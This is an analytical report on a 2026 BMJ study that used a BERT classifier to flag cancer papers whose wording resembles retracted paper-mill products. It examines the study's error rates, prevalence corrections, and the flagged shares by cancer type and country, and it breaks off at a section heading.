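# Which cancer types, years, countries and journals the QUT paper-mill screen flagged

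## What was screened and what a flag means

Paper mills are businesses that produce fake or low-quality research manuscripts and sell them, or places on their author lists. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, published in *The BMJ* in January 2026, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues tried to measure how far papers resembling paper-mill products have spread through cancer research. They trained a language model on retracted paper-mill papers and ran it over 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The model flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%, as similar in wording to the retracted ones.

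A flag means that a paper's wording resembles that of paper-mill papers, not that fraud has been proven. The screen flagged 22% of gastric cancer papers, 21% of bone cancer papers and 20% of liver cancer papers. It flagged 36% of papers whose first author was at a Chinese institution and 20% of those from Iran. The share of papers flagged each year rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to above 15% by the early 2020s. The screen flagged 67% of papers published by Verduci Editore.

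The study's corresponding author is Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia. The team posted an earlier version, *Revealing the paper mill iceberg*, on the preprint server bioRxiv in September 2025. OncLive's *Concerns Escalate About the Fundamental Integrity of Scientific Peer-Reviewed Literature* (2025) cited the preprint's figure of 9.87%.

### Paper mills and their templates

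Paper mills differ from individual cheats in the volume of fake papers they produce. *Paper mill challenges* (2024) describes them as fraudulent organisations that write fake manuscripts, sell authorship slots to academic customers and have got many thousands of papers into peer-reviewed journals. Mills advertise, often with prices, and *BuyTheBy* (2026) is a dataset of 18,710 of their advertisements and 51,812 timestamped prices. After acquiring the publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers and shut 19 journals over two years, according to Scancar and colleagues.

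Adam Day, whose London company Clear Skies builds tools for spotting fake papers, estimated that paper mills produced as many as 2% of the scientific works published in 2022, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Day put the figure for biology and medicine closer to 3% and thought cancer research might be much worse. Part of the reason may be the number of possible combinations of cancer type and drug. Richardson, a researcher who has tracked paper-mill activity, told The ASCO Post that there are hundreds of cancer types and thousands of candidate drugs. A fraudster can pick a pairing, fabricate or plagiarise the data, and write a plausible paper about it.

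Paper mills have good reason to reuse text. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, describes in its explainer *Paper Mills* how they produce genetics papers. They take a genuine study of one gene, substitute another gene that nobody has studied, and often keep the same figures and tables. Jennifer Byrne, a co-author of the BMJ study, and Cyril Labbé drew attention to suspicious papers of this kind in 2017. According to *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, they found strikingly similar, formulaic reports on "knocking down" (suppressing) single human genes in cancer cell lines. Many of these papers shared the same wrong reagent, a genetic sequence that supposedly targeted no human gene but probably did target one.

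A shared mistake is better evidence than shared phrasing because two honest laboratories may well describe a standard experiment in similar words, but they have less reason to make an identical error. A faulty reagent from a common supplier could still lead them to make one. *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* links the errors to mass production, which would also explain the papers' unusually similar text, generic experiments and thin reasons for studying a particular gene.

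That work comes from Byrne and her collaborators. Lou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA*. They located 153,943 papers on non-coding RNA (RNA that cells do not translate into protein, and a popular subject in cancer biology) on a map of the biomedical literature that places papers with similar abstracts close together. Journals had retracted 1.92% of these papers, and 5.92% had comments on PubPeer, a website where readers post concerns about published work. In the cancer region of the map, 7,525 papers shared a title format built around the name of a microRNA, a short type of non-coding RNA. Of those, 7.3% had been retracted and 21.6% had PubPeer comments. One small cluster held 452 papers, 416 of which had "osteosarcoma", a bone cancer, in the title. Lou and colleagues ran image-checking software on 325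 papers from that cluster that had neither a retraction nor a comment, and it marked suspected image duplication in 124.

In another region of the same map, 6,330 papers shared a different title format, but journals had retracted only three of them. A shared format can be a sign of a mill or just a common convention in a field, so Lou and colleagues say that similarity alone should not count as proof of misconduct.

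Scancar and colleagues hypothesized that mill templates extend to titles and abstracts, and that they differ by field and type of publication. They cite some support from Bless and colleagues, who found more word repetition and a narrower vocabulary in the abstracts and full texts of retracted papers. In *Analysis of Cancer Research Discussion Text and References*, Whamond, Barnett and Byrne had looked for traces of templates in discussion sections and reference lists. Titles and abstracts are easy to obtain in bulk, while full texts are often behind paywalls.

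### Building the corpus

In March 2025, the team downloaded all of PubMed, the main public index of biomedical research. They then narrowed down its more than 38 million records in stages.

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Drop abstracts that are missing, truncated, unpunctuated or not in English, and those under 250 or over 4,000 tokens (words or punctuation marks) | 24.8 million |
| Keep 1999 to 2024 and remove duplicates | 20.2 million |
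| Keep only the publication type "journal article" | 17.4 million |
| Keep papers with a cancer keyword in the title or abstract | 2,647,471 |

The third step, which matters most for interpreting the results, removed literature reviews, clinical trials, retraction notices, corrections and expressions of concern. Scancar and colleagues think mills may well target reviews and trials too, but they expect the templates to differ and would want a separate model for each type. The 9.87% is therefore a share of original research articles in a particular PubMed category. OncLive's description of it as a share of "the entire literature" is too broad, and the figure can't be used to estimate how many cancer trials resemble mill products.

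The keyword step was deliberately broad. The list has 39 terms, counting British and American spellings separately, and runs from "cancer", "tumour" and "carcinoma" to "radiotherapy", "checkpoint inhibitor" and rare terms such as "chordoma". Terms could match part of a word, so "sarcoma" also caught "osteosarcoma". The team acknowledges that the corpus includes some papers that are not about cancer. "Tumor", for instance, also matches "tumor necrosis factor", a protein that appears in much inflammation research unrelated to cancer. The team also acknowledges that the list does not cover every cancer term. The finished corpus spans 11,632 journals.

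### What the model learned from

The classifier needed labelled examples of both classes. The team took the paper-mill examples from the database of Retraction Watch, a non-profit group that records retractions. The database listed 64,457 retractions in June 2025. After removing entries that were not in PubMed or were not true retractions, the team found 5,657 tagged "Paper Mill", of which 2,270 were in the cancer corpus. The retraction notice had replaced the original text in 68 of these, leaving 2,202 usable papers.

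The tag's accuracy depends on the retraction notice, because Retraction Watch staff assign the tag from their reading of what the publisher wrote, and publishers investigate in different ways and to different depths. The examples also over-represent mills that publishers have caught. The retracted papers run from 2007 to 2024, and Wiley, through Hindawi, is the most frequent publisher. Their titles often mention microRNAs, long non-coding RNAs and lung cancer. Scancar and colleagues accept that the model will probably miss mills whose writing differs from these examples.

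For the other class, they needed 2,202 presumably genuine papers as controls. A random sample of the corpus would have included undetected paper-mill papers, so they chose papers from places where they expected few of these.

| Control papers | Share of the 2,202 |
|---|---|
| Random papers from institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway | 33% |
| Random papers in *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal* from other countries (not China, Taiwan or the three Nordic countries) | 33% |
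| The most cited cancer papers from Taiwan | 600 papers, 27% |
| Papers from Chinese institutions in the same four journals | 101 papers, 5% |

The study reports 28% for Taiwan, but 600 of 2,202 is 27%. The three Nordic countries had no paper-mill retractions in the database. Taiwan had one in the cancer corpus and is also mostly Mandarin-speaking. The team hoped the Taiwanese and Chinese papers would stop the model from treating Chinese authors' English as a sign of a paper mill, but whether they did is disputed. The team also looked up every control paper on PubPeer and removed any with a reported problem.

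Scancar and colleagues call the controls "proxies for quality research, not verified genuine papers". They are not typical papers either. Every control from outside the four elite journals came from Taiwan or a Nordic country, and the Taiwanese ones were highly cited. The controls include no close counterpart to a routine but honest cell-line study by a hospital team in Egypt or China, published in a middling journal. The team trained the model to tell retracted mill papers from these controls, then applied it to every paper it screened.

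### From sentences to a score

The model is BERT, a 2018 language model that represents each word based on the words before and after it. The team took the standard public version, added a final layer that sorts text into two classes, and trained it further on the labelled papers. They also tried five alternatives, including models that other groups had trained on biomedical text and models that accept longer inputs. They chose BERT because it performed well and needed little computing power, which mattered with 2.6 million papers to screen.

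The team trained the model on 3,082 of the 4,404 labelled papers and tuned it on 771. They held back the remaining 551 as a test, and the model classified 91% of those correctly.

BERT can take in only 512 tokens at a time, and some abstracts are longer. To avoid cutting them off, the team split each title and abstract into sentences. In training, every sentence carried the label of the paper it came from. In screening, the model gave each sentence a probability of belonging to the paper-mill class, and the paper's score was the plain average:

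$$\text{score} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of sentences and $p_i$ is the probability for sentence $i$. The model flagged a paper if its score passed a threshold, which the team chose so as to keep false positives (genuine papers that the model flags) low.

Suppose that a paper has ten sentences, and the model gives four of them a probability of 0.95 and the other six 0.20. The score is (4 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.20) / 10 = 0.50. A few very formulaic sentences therefore do not guarantee a high score if the rest of the abstract looks ordinary. Averaging also reduces the effect of a weakness in the training method, which gave each sentence the label of the paper it came from. A stock opening about how many people die of lung cancer could appear in a mill paper or a genuine one, so it should get a middling probability and have little effect on the average. The average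 ignores the order of the sentences, but the team tested a version that took order into account, and it did no better.

The model's only input was this text. It had no images, data, author names or affiliations, so it could not check whether an experiment took place. Leaving out the country does not remove the hints that wording carries about the topic and the authors' first language.

The 3,853 papers used for training and tuning stayed in the corpus for the screening, but this makes little difference to the total. They include 1,926 paper-mill papers, which would be 0.7% of the flagged papers even if the model flagged every one (a calculation from the study's counts). The team resampled the corpus at random 1,000 times to get the 95% confidence interval around the main result, 9.83% to 9.90%. The interval reflects random sampling variation, which is tiny with this many papers, and doesn't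 account for the model's own mistakes.

### Labels, shares and counts

To break the results down by country, the team assigned each paper to the country of its first author's institution. A paper with a first author in Milan and ten co-authors in Shanghai therefore counts as Italian. The country label does not show where any mill operates. The team also recorded each paper's publisher and took journal impact factors from SCImago, a journal-ranking service.

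PubMed has no dedicated field for cancer type or research area, so the team used AI labelling to infer both from the title, the abstract and PubMed's subject headings. This adds a second source of error, because a mislabelled paper counts in the wrong group even if its flag is right. A paper can also belong to several research areas, so the counts of flagged papers by area do not add up to 261,245.

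Groups can rank in opposite orders by flagged share (the percentage of their papers flagged) and flagged count (the number flagged). The model flagged 8,458 of 39,433 bone cancer papers (21%) and 26,730 of 136,719 liver cancer papers (20%). Bone cancer has the higher share, but liver cancer has more than three times as many flagged papers because researchers publish about three and a half times as many papers on it. The share shows how likely a paper in a field is to be flagged, while the count is more useful to a publisher planning how many papers to re-examine.

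### What can lie behind a flag

In QUT's press release (2026), Barnett called the tool a "scientific spam filter". The comparison is fair because both flag items by resemblance, so a flagged paper, like an email in a spam folder, needs checking before anyone discards it.

Scancar and colleagues give five possible explanations for a flag. The paper may be a mill product, show signs of some other misconduct, be original work that a mill copied, or be original work by people who drew inspiration from mill papers, presumably without knowing what they were. The model may also be wrong. If a mill turned a genuine gene study into a template, as in Full Fact's recipe, the study will resemble all of its copies, and a model trained on the copies may well flag it. Nobody can tell from the score which explanation applies, because BERT does not show which features of the text produced it.

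The OncLive commentary describes manuscripts as "identified as fraudulent" and adds only in the next paragraph that the model does not prove fraud. The team's own practice is more careful. Three journals from one large publisher are testing the model on new cancer submissions, where a flag only prompts a closer look. People make the final decision with the help of other tools, and the journals never reject a manuscript on the flag alone.

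The study makes claims about groups of papers, which Barnett has argued are safer than claims about individual papers. In a later project, Barnett's team ran the same model over 33,159 papers from 20 molecular oncology journals, and it flagged 4,085. When Day raised the problem of false positives, Barnett replied that some of the flagged papers may be genuine but that the sample was large enough for the overall trend to hold (reported by 许, 2026, in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*). That is right if errors fall evenly across the literature, but a large sample does not correct errors that fall more heavily on one group than another. If genuine gastric cancer papers share more vocabulary with the retracted papers than genuine breast cancer papers do, gastric cancer will show a higher flagged share however many papers the team screens.

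## How many flagged papers may be genuine

The number of genuine papers among the 261,245 flagged depends mainly on how often the model flags a genuine paper by mistake. Scancar and colleagues measured this error rate in two tests, and it was five times as high in one as in the other.

The internal test used the 551 labelled papers held back from training. For the external test, the team took 3,094 suspected paper-mill papers from lists compiled by image-integrity experts, who look for manipulated figures, and added 3,100 new control papers. None of the papers in the external test were in the training set.

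| Measure | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all papers classified correctly) | 91% (502 of 551) | 93% (5,771 of 6,194) |
| Sensitivity (share of paper-mill papers flagged) | 87% (239 of 276) | 87% (2,698 of 3,094) |
| Specificity (share of genuine papers left unflagged) | 96% (263 of 275) | 99% (3,073 of 3,100) |

The model wrongly flagged 12 of the 275 controls in the internal test (4.4%) and 27 of the 3,100 in the external test (0.9%).

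Accuracy combines the results for paper-mill papers and controls, so it depends on the mix of the two in the test. Both tests were about half paper-mill papers and half controls. In a literature where only 10% of papers came from mills, a model that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate. In its press release, QUT reported the internal accuracy of 91% as the share of suspicious papers the model "correctly identified", which was actually 87%. The release doesn't include a false positive rate, which readers need to judge how many of the quarter of a million flagged papers may be genuine.

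### The share of flagged papers that come from mills

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged papers that really come from paper mills. It depends on sensitivity, on specificity and on how common mill papers are in the literature, which nobody knows:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se \times p}{Se \times p + (1 - Sp) \times (1 - p)}$$

Here $Se$ is sensitivity, $Sp$ is specificity and $p$ is the true prevalence, the share of all papers that come from mills. The top of the fraction is the mill papers the model flags. The bottom adds the genuine papers it flags.

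Scancar and colleagues estimated how many flagged papers would be genuine if 10% of all papers came from mills. Among 1,000 papers, 100 would then come from mills and 900 would be genuine. With the internal test's error rates, the model would flag 87 mill papers and 39 genuine ones, so 69% of the 126 flagged papers would come from mills. The team rounds this to "approximately 0.7" and concludes that around 30% of flagged papers would be false positives. With the external test's error rates, which the team does not apply here, the model would still flag 87 mill papers but only 8 genuine ones, so 92% of flagged papers would come from mills.

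If 10% of papers came from mills, as in the example, the model would flag 12.6% of all papers at the internal error rates, but it flagged only 9.87% of the corpus. So if those error rates are right, fewer than 10% of the papers come from mills, and the predictive value is below 0.7.

### Correcting the 9.87% for the model's errors

The flagged share $f$ is the sum of the mill papers that the model catches and the genuine papers that it flags by mistake:

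$$f = Se \times p + (1 - Sp) \times (1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives an estimate of the true prevalence:

$$p = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Scancar and colleagues did not apply it, so the figures below are this report's calculations from their counts.

| Estimate for the whole corpus | Internal error rates | External error rates |
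|---|---|---|
| Papers that come from mills | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Flagged papers that are genuine | about 108,000 (41% of flags) | about 21,000 (8% of flags) |
| Mill papers that the model missed | about 24,000 | about 35,000 |

With the external figures, the estimate rises above 9.87% because the mill papers the model missed outnumber the genuine papers it flagged. With the internal figures, the estimate falls by about a third because wrongly flagged papers far outnumber missed ones.

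This range understates the uncertainty. The internal specificity is estimated from only 12 mistakes among 275 papers, and the 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from about 2.5% to 7.5%. The formula gives a prevalence of 9% at the lower error rate and 3% at the higher one.

The published interval of 9.83% to 9.90% is so much narrower because it covers only random sampling variation. Every paper kept its original flag each time the team resampled the corpus, so a genuine paper that the model had flagged by mistake still counted as flagged. The textbook formula for the sampling error of a percentage gives the same interval:

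$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.0987 \times 0.9013}{2{,}647{,}471}} \approx 0.0004$$

That is 0.04 percentage points on either side. Scancar and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals for sensitivity or specificity because, they said, they had measured performance on fixed sets of papers.

Sensitivity is also uncertain, because the mill papers in the two tests cover similar subjects and had already been caught by publishers or image experts. If the model misses a larger share of papers from other mills, the true prevalence is higher.

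### Whether the controls were too easy

A specificity figure applies only to papers similar to the controls used to measure it. These controls came largely from elite journals and Nordic institutions, and the team accepts that this choice may have increased the difference between genuine and fabricated text. If ordinary genuine papers look more like mill papers than these controls do, the actual false positive rate is higher than in either test.

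The gap between the two tests supports the same conclusion. Chance does not easily explain it, since the 95% interval for the external error rate runs only from about 0.6% to 1.3%. Unlike the internal controls, the external ones included no highly cited Taiwanese papers, and they may have been easier to classify. This matters for the pooled result Scancar and colleagues report, 39 false positives among 3,375 controls, because more than nine in ten of those controls come from the external test.

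Fletcher and Stevenson (2025), in *Predicting retracted research*, made a harder comparison by pairing each retracted paper with a non-retracted one from the same journal and year. This removed many of the differences in field, house style and period that a model could otherwise use to tell the two groups apart. On their balanced set of 9,028 papers, BERT classified only 61% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It labelled about 40% of the non-retracted papers as retracted. Their best model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2, reached 68%.

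Those results do not apply directly to the QUT screen. Fletcher and Stevenson were predicting retraction for any reason, including honest error, and an honest mistake in the data may not be detectable from the abstract. They also retrained only the last layers of BERT, which usually gives weaker results than retraining the whole model. Some of their non-retracted papers may be undetected mill products, so some papers that seemed wrongly flagged may have been flagged correctly.

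Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, drew both retracted and non-retracted papers from PubMed at large, and 22% of the papers in their general test set were retracted. Five language models they trained as simple classifiers had F1 scores between 58 and 61. F1 combines the share of retracted papers that a model catches with the share of its flags that are right, on a scale up to 100. With the same mix of papers, the QUT model's test results would translate into an F1 of about 86 (internal) or 92 (external). Part of the difference comes from Chen and colleagues' harder task of predicting retraction in general, but some very likely comes from the controls.

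Such models may also learn to recognise poor writing. *Detecting Fraud-Associated Characteristics in the Medical AI Literature* describes a classifier that looked for seven kinds of warning sign in 2,478 papers on medical AI. Its most useful features were vocabulary diversity and the number of references, ahead of signals specific to fraud. The preprint attributes this to Hindawi's mass retractions in 2021 and 2022, which dominated the retracted papers. Hindawi papers are also prominent in the QUT training set. If BERT learned partly to detect poor writing, papers in *Cell* would pass easily, and an honest but clumsily written abstract would be more likely to be flagged than the tests suggest.

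### Low flagged shares limit the error rate

Some groups in the corpus provide a check on false positives without controls. A group's flagged share is a weighted average of the rates at which the model flags the group's mill papers and its genuine papers. As long as the model flags mill papers at least as often as genuine ones, the false positive rate for the group can't be higher than its flagged share.

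The model flagged about 1% of papers from the early 2000s and 2% of papers with a US first author (10,511 papers). Its false positive rate, the share of genuine papers it flagged, was therefore at most about 1% for the first group and 2% for the second. The rate would be that high only if nearly every flag in the group were a mistake.

Both ceilings are below the 4.4% error rate from the internal test. If the model wrongly flagged 4.4% of genuine papers in every group, no group could have a flagged share as low as 2%. The correction formula, applied to US papers with the internal test's figures, gives a prevalence of about −3%, which is impossible. So either 4.4% is too high for the literature as a whole, or the model makes more mistakes in some groups than in others.

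If the US ceiling held everywhere, at most about 48,000 of the flagged papers, or 18%, would be genuine. But it may not. The team's retracted examples date mostly from 2013 to 2023, so a genuine paper from 2001 is unlikely to share their subjects and stock phrases, while a genuine 2020 paper on microRNAs might share many of them.

For groups with high flagged shares, the ceiling rules out very little. The model flagged 22% of gastric cancer papers, so its false positive rate there could be anything up to 22%. Suppose that it catches 87% of mill papers in this field, as it did in the tests. The same flagged share then fits very different situations:

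| False positive rate in gastric cancer | Share of gastric cancer papers from mills |
|---|---|
| 1% | 25% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 3% |

People would have to check a sample of gastric cancer papers by hand to find out which row is closest to the truth, because the flagged share alone is not enough to tell.

### Signs that the flags carry information

Scancar and colleagues also ran the model on 873 cancer papers that three earlier studies had reported for wrong nucleotide sequences, problem cell lines or both. It flagged about 72% of them, including 75% of the 567 papers in the largest group and 66% of 113 papers from two high-impact journals, *Molecular Cancer* and *Oncogene*. The model had no information about the reagents, so its flags and the reported errors are separate evidence against the same papers.

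The 72% is not a sensitivity figure, because honest laboratories also make such errors. A fairer baseline than the 9.87% for the whole corpus would be the share flagged among error-free papers on similar genes. Papers that report gene sequences and cell lines are closer in subject to the retracted papers than, say, a survey of cancer nurses, so the model would probably flag more of them even if their reagents were correct.

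Cit
ation patterns are another clue to whether flagged papers are genuine. Barnett's team published its later study of molecular oncology journals in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. According to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), flagged papers received 50–100% more citations than other papers within one to three years of publication, but had fewer readers. They mostly cited, and were cited by, other flagged papers.

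Shared subject matter could explain part of this, since papers on the same topic tend to cite each other. But mills that cite the papers they produce would bring those papers more citations and fewer readers, and it is harder to see why a popular topic would do both. The finding counts against most flags being random mistakes. However, it is a difference between group averages and could easily appear even if a third of the flagged papers were genuine.

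### Other estimates of how common mill papers are

Scancar and colleagues compare their 9.87% with Adam Day's estimate of about 3% for biology and medicine, from an unpublished analysis reported by *Nature* in 2023. That analysis found more than 400,000 articles over two decades with strong textual similarities to known paper-mill products, including around 70,000 published in 2022, according to the *Nature* passage in beSpacific's *How big is science's fake-paper problem?*

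Both analyses counted papers that resemble mill products, but Day's 3% is for 2022 alone, while the 9.87% is an average over 26 years, many of which had few flags. QUT puts the model's flagged share for 2022 at over 16%, about five times Day's figure. In absolute numbers, the model flagged nearly two-thirds as many papers in cancer research alone as Day found in all of science.

Cancer research may have more mill papers than the rest of medicine, as Day suspected. The two tools also have separate similarity thresholds, and false positives could account for much of the difference between their results. At the internal error rate, genuine papers flagged by mistake would make up about 4% of the corpus, more than Day's entire 3% estimate for biology and medicine. The prevalence corrected for that error rate is 6.7%, still more than double Day's estimate.

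An estimate based on errors instead of wording is lower than the 9.87%. Byrne told a US House of Representatives hearing in July 2022 that nearly 6% of 12,000 cancer papers had errors that could signal paper-mill involvement, according to GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research*. Such a count misses mill papers without these errors and includes some papers with honest mistakes. The figure is close to the 6.7%, but the two measure different things in different sets of papers.

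Figures for submissions tend to be higher because they include manuscripts that journals later reject. In an analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers, between 2% and 46% were suspect, depending on the journal, and Wiley has said that its detection tool flags up to one in seven. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that over a fifth of newly published medical articles have problems that may lead to retraction, but this includes many problems unrelated to paper mills.

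Two more recent figures are close to the QUT result, but neither confirms it. 许 reported that the model flagged 12.3% of papers from 2012 to 2023 in the molecular oncology study. The QUT result came from the same model, so any tendency to flag genuine papers would raise both figures. The preprint on medical AI papers put 9.1% of those without a retraction label in its "high" or "very high" risk tiers. It covered a different field, its classifier used citation anomalies and co-author networks as well as text, and the percentage depends on where its developers set the tier boundaries.

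## Stomach, bone, liver and lung cancer

The screen flagged a higher share of papers on gastric (stomach) cancer than on any other cancer type, with bone and liver cancer close behind. For most types, the share was between 10% and 15%. Breast, skin, prostate and blood cancers had the lowest shares, though Scancar and colleagues give no percentages for them in the text.

| Cancer type | Papers in the corpus | Flagged count | Flagged share |
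|---|---|---|---|
| Gastric | 82,690 | 18,398 | 22% |
| Bone | 39,433 | 8,458 | 21% |
| Liver | 136,719 | 26,730 | 20% |
| Lung | not stated | 28,435 | not stated |

Gastric, bone and liver cancer together account for about a tenth of the corpus but a fifth of the flagged papers. Excluding them would lower the overall flagged share only from 9.9% to 8.7%, assuming that no paper counts under two of them.

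### Why lung cancer is a separate case

Lung cancer has the most flagged papers, and QUT's press release lists it with gastric, liver and bone cancer as having "especially high rates". The study doesn't clearly support including lung cancer. Its abstract lists only the other three as overrepresented, and its text doesn't give the share of lung cancer papers that were flagged.

Liver cancer ranks third in the text, so lung cancer's flagged share should be below liver cancer's 19.6%. Given the count of flagged lung cancer papers, the corpus would then have more than about 145,000 lung cancer papers in total. If the share is in the ordinary range of 10% to 15%, the total is between 190,000 and 284,000. The press release could be right if the share is higher, for example 18%, but it may also reflect a large number of flagged papers being mistaken for a high rate.

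### How much China's share of the papers explains

Scancar and colleagues suggest that gastric and liver cancer have high flagged shares partly because both diseases are common in China, the country with the highest flagged share. The number of patients affects a cancer's flagged share only indirectly, through the proportion of papers on that cancer that come from Chinese institutions.

The study's counts make it possible to work out how many would be needed. The model flagged 35.7% of papers with a Chinese first author and 3.9% of all others. If those two rates held for every cancer type, the flagged share $f$ would depend only on $c$, the proportion of papers from China:

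$$f = 0.357c + 0.039(1 - c)$$

In that case, 58% of gastric cancer papers, 55% of bone cancer papers and 49% of liver cancer papers would have to come from China, compared with 19% of papers in the whole corpus.

Bibliometric studies, which count publications by country, subject and year, mostly find lower proportions than these. *Gastric Cancer* had country data for 23,604 articles published from 1972 onwards, and 8,931 of them (38%) involved China. By 2013–2017, China accounted for 51% of the output of the ten most productive countries. For hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, *A systematic review of progress on hepatocellular carcinoma research* puts China's share at 35% over 30 years. *Global trends of targeted therapy for hepatocellular carcinoma*, which covers a narrower field, puts it at 48% for 2008 to 2022.

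The figures for osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, are similar. China contributed 869 of the 2,258 publications (38%) in *A 10-year bibliometric analysis of osteosarcoma and cure from 2010 to 2019*. It contributed 417 of 821 (51%) in *Research trends and hotspots in the immune microenvironment related to osteosarcoma*, which covers publications up to 2023. Putting these proportions into the formula gives the share of papers that would be flagged because of the national mix alone.

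| Cancer type | Chinese share needed | Chinese share in publication counts | Flagged share predicted | Flagged share observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastric | 58% | 38% to 51% | 16% to 20% | 22% |
| Bone | 55% | 38% to 51% | 16% to 20% | 21% |
| Liver | 49% | 35% to 48% | 15% to 19% | 20% |

The mix of countries explains about half of the gap between each cancer and the corpus average if the low figures are right, and most of it if the high figures are. For liver cancer, it could explain nearly all of the gap. The low figures are probably too low for recent years, because they include periods when China published much less, while the corpus runs to 2024. The high figures for bone and liver cancer come from narrower subjects, which may not be typical of research on those cancers.

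China's share of gastric cancer research varies widely by subject. In *Global research landscape of ferroptosis in gastric cancer*, which covers a form of cell death that laboratories have studied intensively in recent years, 351 of 378 papers (93%) had a corresponding author in China. In *Visual analysis of the research hotspots in neoadjuvant therapy*, which covers treatment given before stomach cancer surgery, China's share was 20% of 2,390 papers. Part of the difference is due to timing, since the first count starts in 2017 and the second in 1991.

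The gastric cancer study and the QUT team also count countries differently. The counts for the study's seven leading countries add up to more than its total number of papers, so it must credit some papers to more than one country. The QUT team used only the first author's country, so 38% may overstate China's share by the team's definition.

The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that the calculation treats 35.7% as the rate for Chinese papers on any subject, when it is an average across all the subjects Chinese institutions publish on. If they publish a lot of gastric cancer research and the model tends to flag such research, the subject has already raised the national rate. Separating the effect of subject from the effect of country would require the flagged share for each cancer type within each country, which the article does not report.

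Japan published 8,454 of the gastric cancer articles in the bibliometric count, nearly as many as China, so its papers would be a good place to look for an effect of the subject apart from China's share of it. There is such an effect if the model flags Japanese papers on gastric cancer much more often than Japanese papers on other cancers.

### Misidentified cell lines

Scancar and colleagues also point to misidentified cell lines in gastric and liver cancer research. A cell line is a population of cells, often from one patient's tumour, that keeps dividing in the laboratory. If faster-growing cells from another line get into the culture, they can replace the original cells while the label on the flask stays the same. The most common contaminant is HeLa, which researchers established in 1951 from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer. A laboratory can therefore publish results about stomach cancer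 after experimenting on cervical cancer cells. A DNA test called short tandem repeat profiling can detect the mix-up.

Souren, Fusenig and colleagues (2022), in *Cell line authentication*, examined 747 manuscripts that the *International Journal of Cancer* considered for peer review between July 2018 and June 2021. These manuscripts used 4,138 human cell lines, counting each use separately, and 216 (5%) were misidentified. The rate was 25.4% among the gastric cancer lines and 16% among the liver cancer lines. The BMJ study cites this work but misreads the rates as shares of all misidentified cell lines, giving 25% for gastric lines and 15% for liver lines.

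The correction changes little for that journal. Three supposed gastric lines in Souren and colleagues' list of frequent problem lines account for 41 of the 216 cases (19%), and three supposed liver lines account for 35 (16%). The BMJ study's wording is much less accurate as a description of the number of different lines. An international committee, ICLAC, maintains the standard list, the *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines* (2026). The version used in *Research reporting guidelines for cell lines* had 582 entries, of which only 21 (under 4%) were supposedly of liver origin, though a few misidentified liver lines appear repeatedly in manuscripts.

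BGC-823 and BEL-7402 are two of these recurring problem lines. Researchers in China established BGC-823 as a gastric cancer line and BEL-7402 as a liver cancer line, but both turned out to be HeLa. The Cellosaurus entry *BGC-823 (CVCL_3360)* lists an African American donor and human papillomavirus type 18, both consistent with HeLa's origin in Henrietta Lacks's tumour. As far as Souren and colleagues know, only Chinese groups use these lines. A Chinese cell bank reported the contamination in a 2015 survey, in which 59 of 69 samples of lines established in China were misidentified.

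It is less clear how a wrong cell line would lead to a flag. The model uses only titles and abstracts, which in Souren and colleagues' experience rarely name cell lines. Where a name does appear, the model may have learned to associate it with retracted paper-mill papers, and would then give a higher score to an honest paper that used the same line. Otherwise the connection is indirect. Wrong cell lines and paper mills may be common in the same fields because neither gets much checking there.

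Honest researchers also use these cell lines. Souren and colleagues report that several Chinese cell banks and companies distribute HeLa-contaminated stocks, sometimes with misleading authentication reports. One journal retracted a 2018 gastric cancer paper because its two main cell lines, SGC-7901 and BGC-823, were contaminated, but the editors found no evidence of misconduct (*RETRACTION*, 2025).

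Other cases look worse. The *Retraction Note* (2026) for a gastric cancer paper by Wei, Li and colleagues lists three contaminated cell lines, images of cell growth that did not look natural, contradictory protein results and references that did not support the text. The contamination alone would not distinguish that paper from the 2018 one. Papers that use contaminated lines can still be influential. The liver cancer study in Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature journal retracts error-ridden cancer biology paper cited nearly 200 times* (2026) relied mainly on SMMC-7721, another HeLa-contaminated line.

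Cell lines that may never have existed are better evidence of fabrication. Oste, Pathmendra and colleagues (2024), in *Misspellings or "miscellings"*, found 235 papers that treated seven unverifiable names as independent cell lines. They could find no publication describing how these lines were established. Most of the names, such as BGC-803, MGC-823 and HGC-7901, look like scrambled versions of the gastric lines BGC-823, MGC-803 and SGC-7901. A typing error can produce a name like that once, but it is harder to see how an honest laboratory would run experiments on a cell line that may not exist.

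There is also evidence that some authors publish after learning of the problem. Souren and colleagues followed up 63 manuscripts that their journal had rejected for serious cell line problems, which it had explained to the authors. Other journals published 50 of them, and 45 still contained the data from the misidentified lines. In five cases, the data from a known bad line reappeared under another line's name, which is misconduct but doesn't require a paper mill.

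Cell lines don't explain the ranking well beyond gastric and liver cancer. In *Investigation of Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 278 Widely Used Tumor Cell Lines*, HeLa had contaminated lines that supposedly came from ten kinds of tumour, including liver, stomach, lung, colon and breast. Yet breast cancer has one of the lowest flagged shares in the QUT screen, and bone cancer, which has the second highest, was not among the ten. Souren and colleagues' most frequent problem lines don't include any from bone cancer either.

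### Whether the model finds what it was trained on

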